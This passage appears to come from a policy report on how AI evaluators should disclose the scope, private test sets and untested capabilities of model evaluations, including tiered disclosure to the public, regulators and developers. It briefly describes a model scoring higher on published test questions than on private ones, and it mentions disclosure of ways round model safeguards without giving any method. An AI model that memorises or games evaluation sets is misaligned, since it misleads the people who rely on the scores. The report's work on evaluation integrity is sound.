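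Evaluators can also detect the problem by withholding questions. Suppose an evaluator splits 300 questions at random, publishes 100 and keeps 200 private. A later model scores 90 percent on the published questions and 70 percent on the private ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 4.4 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be chance, and the evaluator should report the lower score. SecureBio keeps private sets of tasks to protect its evaluations.

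A scope statement can name the capability tested without revealing the tasks. A developer can't memorise anything useful from "We tested movement between machines with 40 private tasks". Naming the capability might lead the developer to work on that skill, or on refusals in that area, and to neglect areas that nobody tests. But a developer that works with several evaluators can learn what they test anyway, and a public list also lets other evaluators see the neglected areas and test them.

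### Do people read disclaimers?

Many readers will skip a page of caveats, and some evaluators will fill it with sentences that protect them but don't inform readers. For example, "No evaluation can be exhaustive" would fit any report. An editor can delete any caveat that would be equally true of a different model.

The remaining text should be short, and its length can depend on the stakes. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. A comparison of models for drafting emails may need only the version, the tasks and the margin of error, while a claim that a model cannot help someone attack hospitals needs all twelve fields.

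A gap that could reverse the conclusion belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that a journalist or a minister's adviser who copies only that line includes both. For example, an evaluator could write, "The model failed all 200 website tasks; we did not test movement between machines." Evaluators can put less important gaps in a table further down.

A standard form would help regular readers learn where to look. ISED expects templates to become more common and points to one from CAISI. It also warns that overly rigid rules could limit new methods or encourage evaluators to game them. A form with twelve fixed headings and free text under each seems a fair compromise, since evaluators could write as much as the test requires and readers would notice if a heading were missing.

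### Liability and loss of access

Evaluators have their own reasons to keep quiet. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test in good faith. Evaluators might also fear that, after an accident, a written list of gaps will be used as proof that they knew what they had missed.

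The second fear seems backwards. If a hospital relied on "no serious capability found" and criminals then moved through its network, the evaluator would be better off having stated that it had not tested such movement, because the statement would have warned the hospital and silence may have misled it. How a court would see it depends on the country and the contract, so evaluators should take legal advice on the wording. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours only for auditors who follow established best practices, so that someone can still be held liable. Publishing a complete scope statement could be one of those practices.

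Losing access is the more realistic danger. A line such as "the developer refused our request for reasoning traces" embarrasses the developer, who can choose a more discreet evaluator next time. A single evaluator has little protection against this. If every evaluator used the same twelve fields, the line would be routine, and a developer would gain nothing by switching. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement for a similar reason, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Until such terms exist, the evaluator should get the developer to agree to the fields before testing starts, when neither side knows whether the entries will be embarrassing.

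### Who should see the full list

Most of these objections concern what the public sees, so one answer is to publish a summary and give the full statement to fewer people. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests a redacted public version and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The table applies this idea to the parts of a scope statement most likely to be sensitive.

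| Information | Public | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested capabilities | Every domain, or the number withheld | Every domain, with the reason for any secrecy | Every domain it could help to test |
| Test questions | Type, number and how the evaluator made them | Samples, under security controls | Published questions only |
| Ways round the safeguards | Whether the evaluator found any | The full method | The full method, as early as possible |
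| Redacted passages | A mark in the text and the effect on the conclusions | The full text | The passages it asked to remove |

The public version should keep all twelve headings, even where an entry reads only "withheld for security". The official can then see that information was withheld and ask the regulator about it. Without the heading, the official couldn't tell whether a test was kept secret or never done.

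A hospital does not fit neatly into any of the three groups, because it is neither a government nor an oversight body but has more at stake than a casual reader. The health ministry could ask to see the full statement on hospitals' behalf, or a hospital buying a model could make access to the statement a condition of the contract.

Tiered disclosure also depends on the regulator who sees the full list. It can tell the public whether the summary is fair only if it has staff who understand the tests and is free to say what they find. The US government told its own testing centre to stop publishing, so outsiders have little reason to assume that a US official who found a summary misleading could say so. The summary should therefore be usable without anyone vouching for it. To be useful to the hospital official, it must at least name the steps of the attack that nobody tested.
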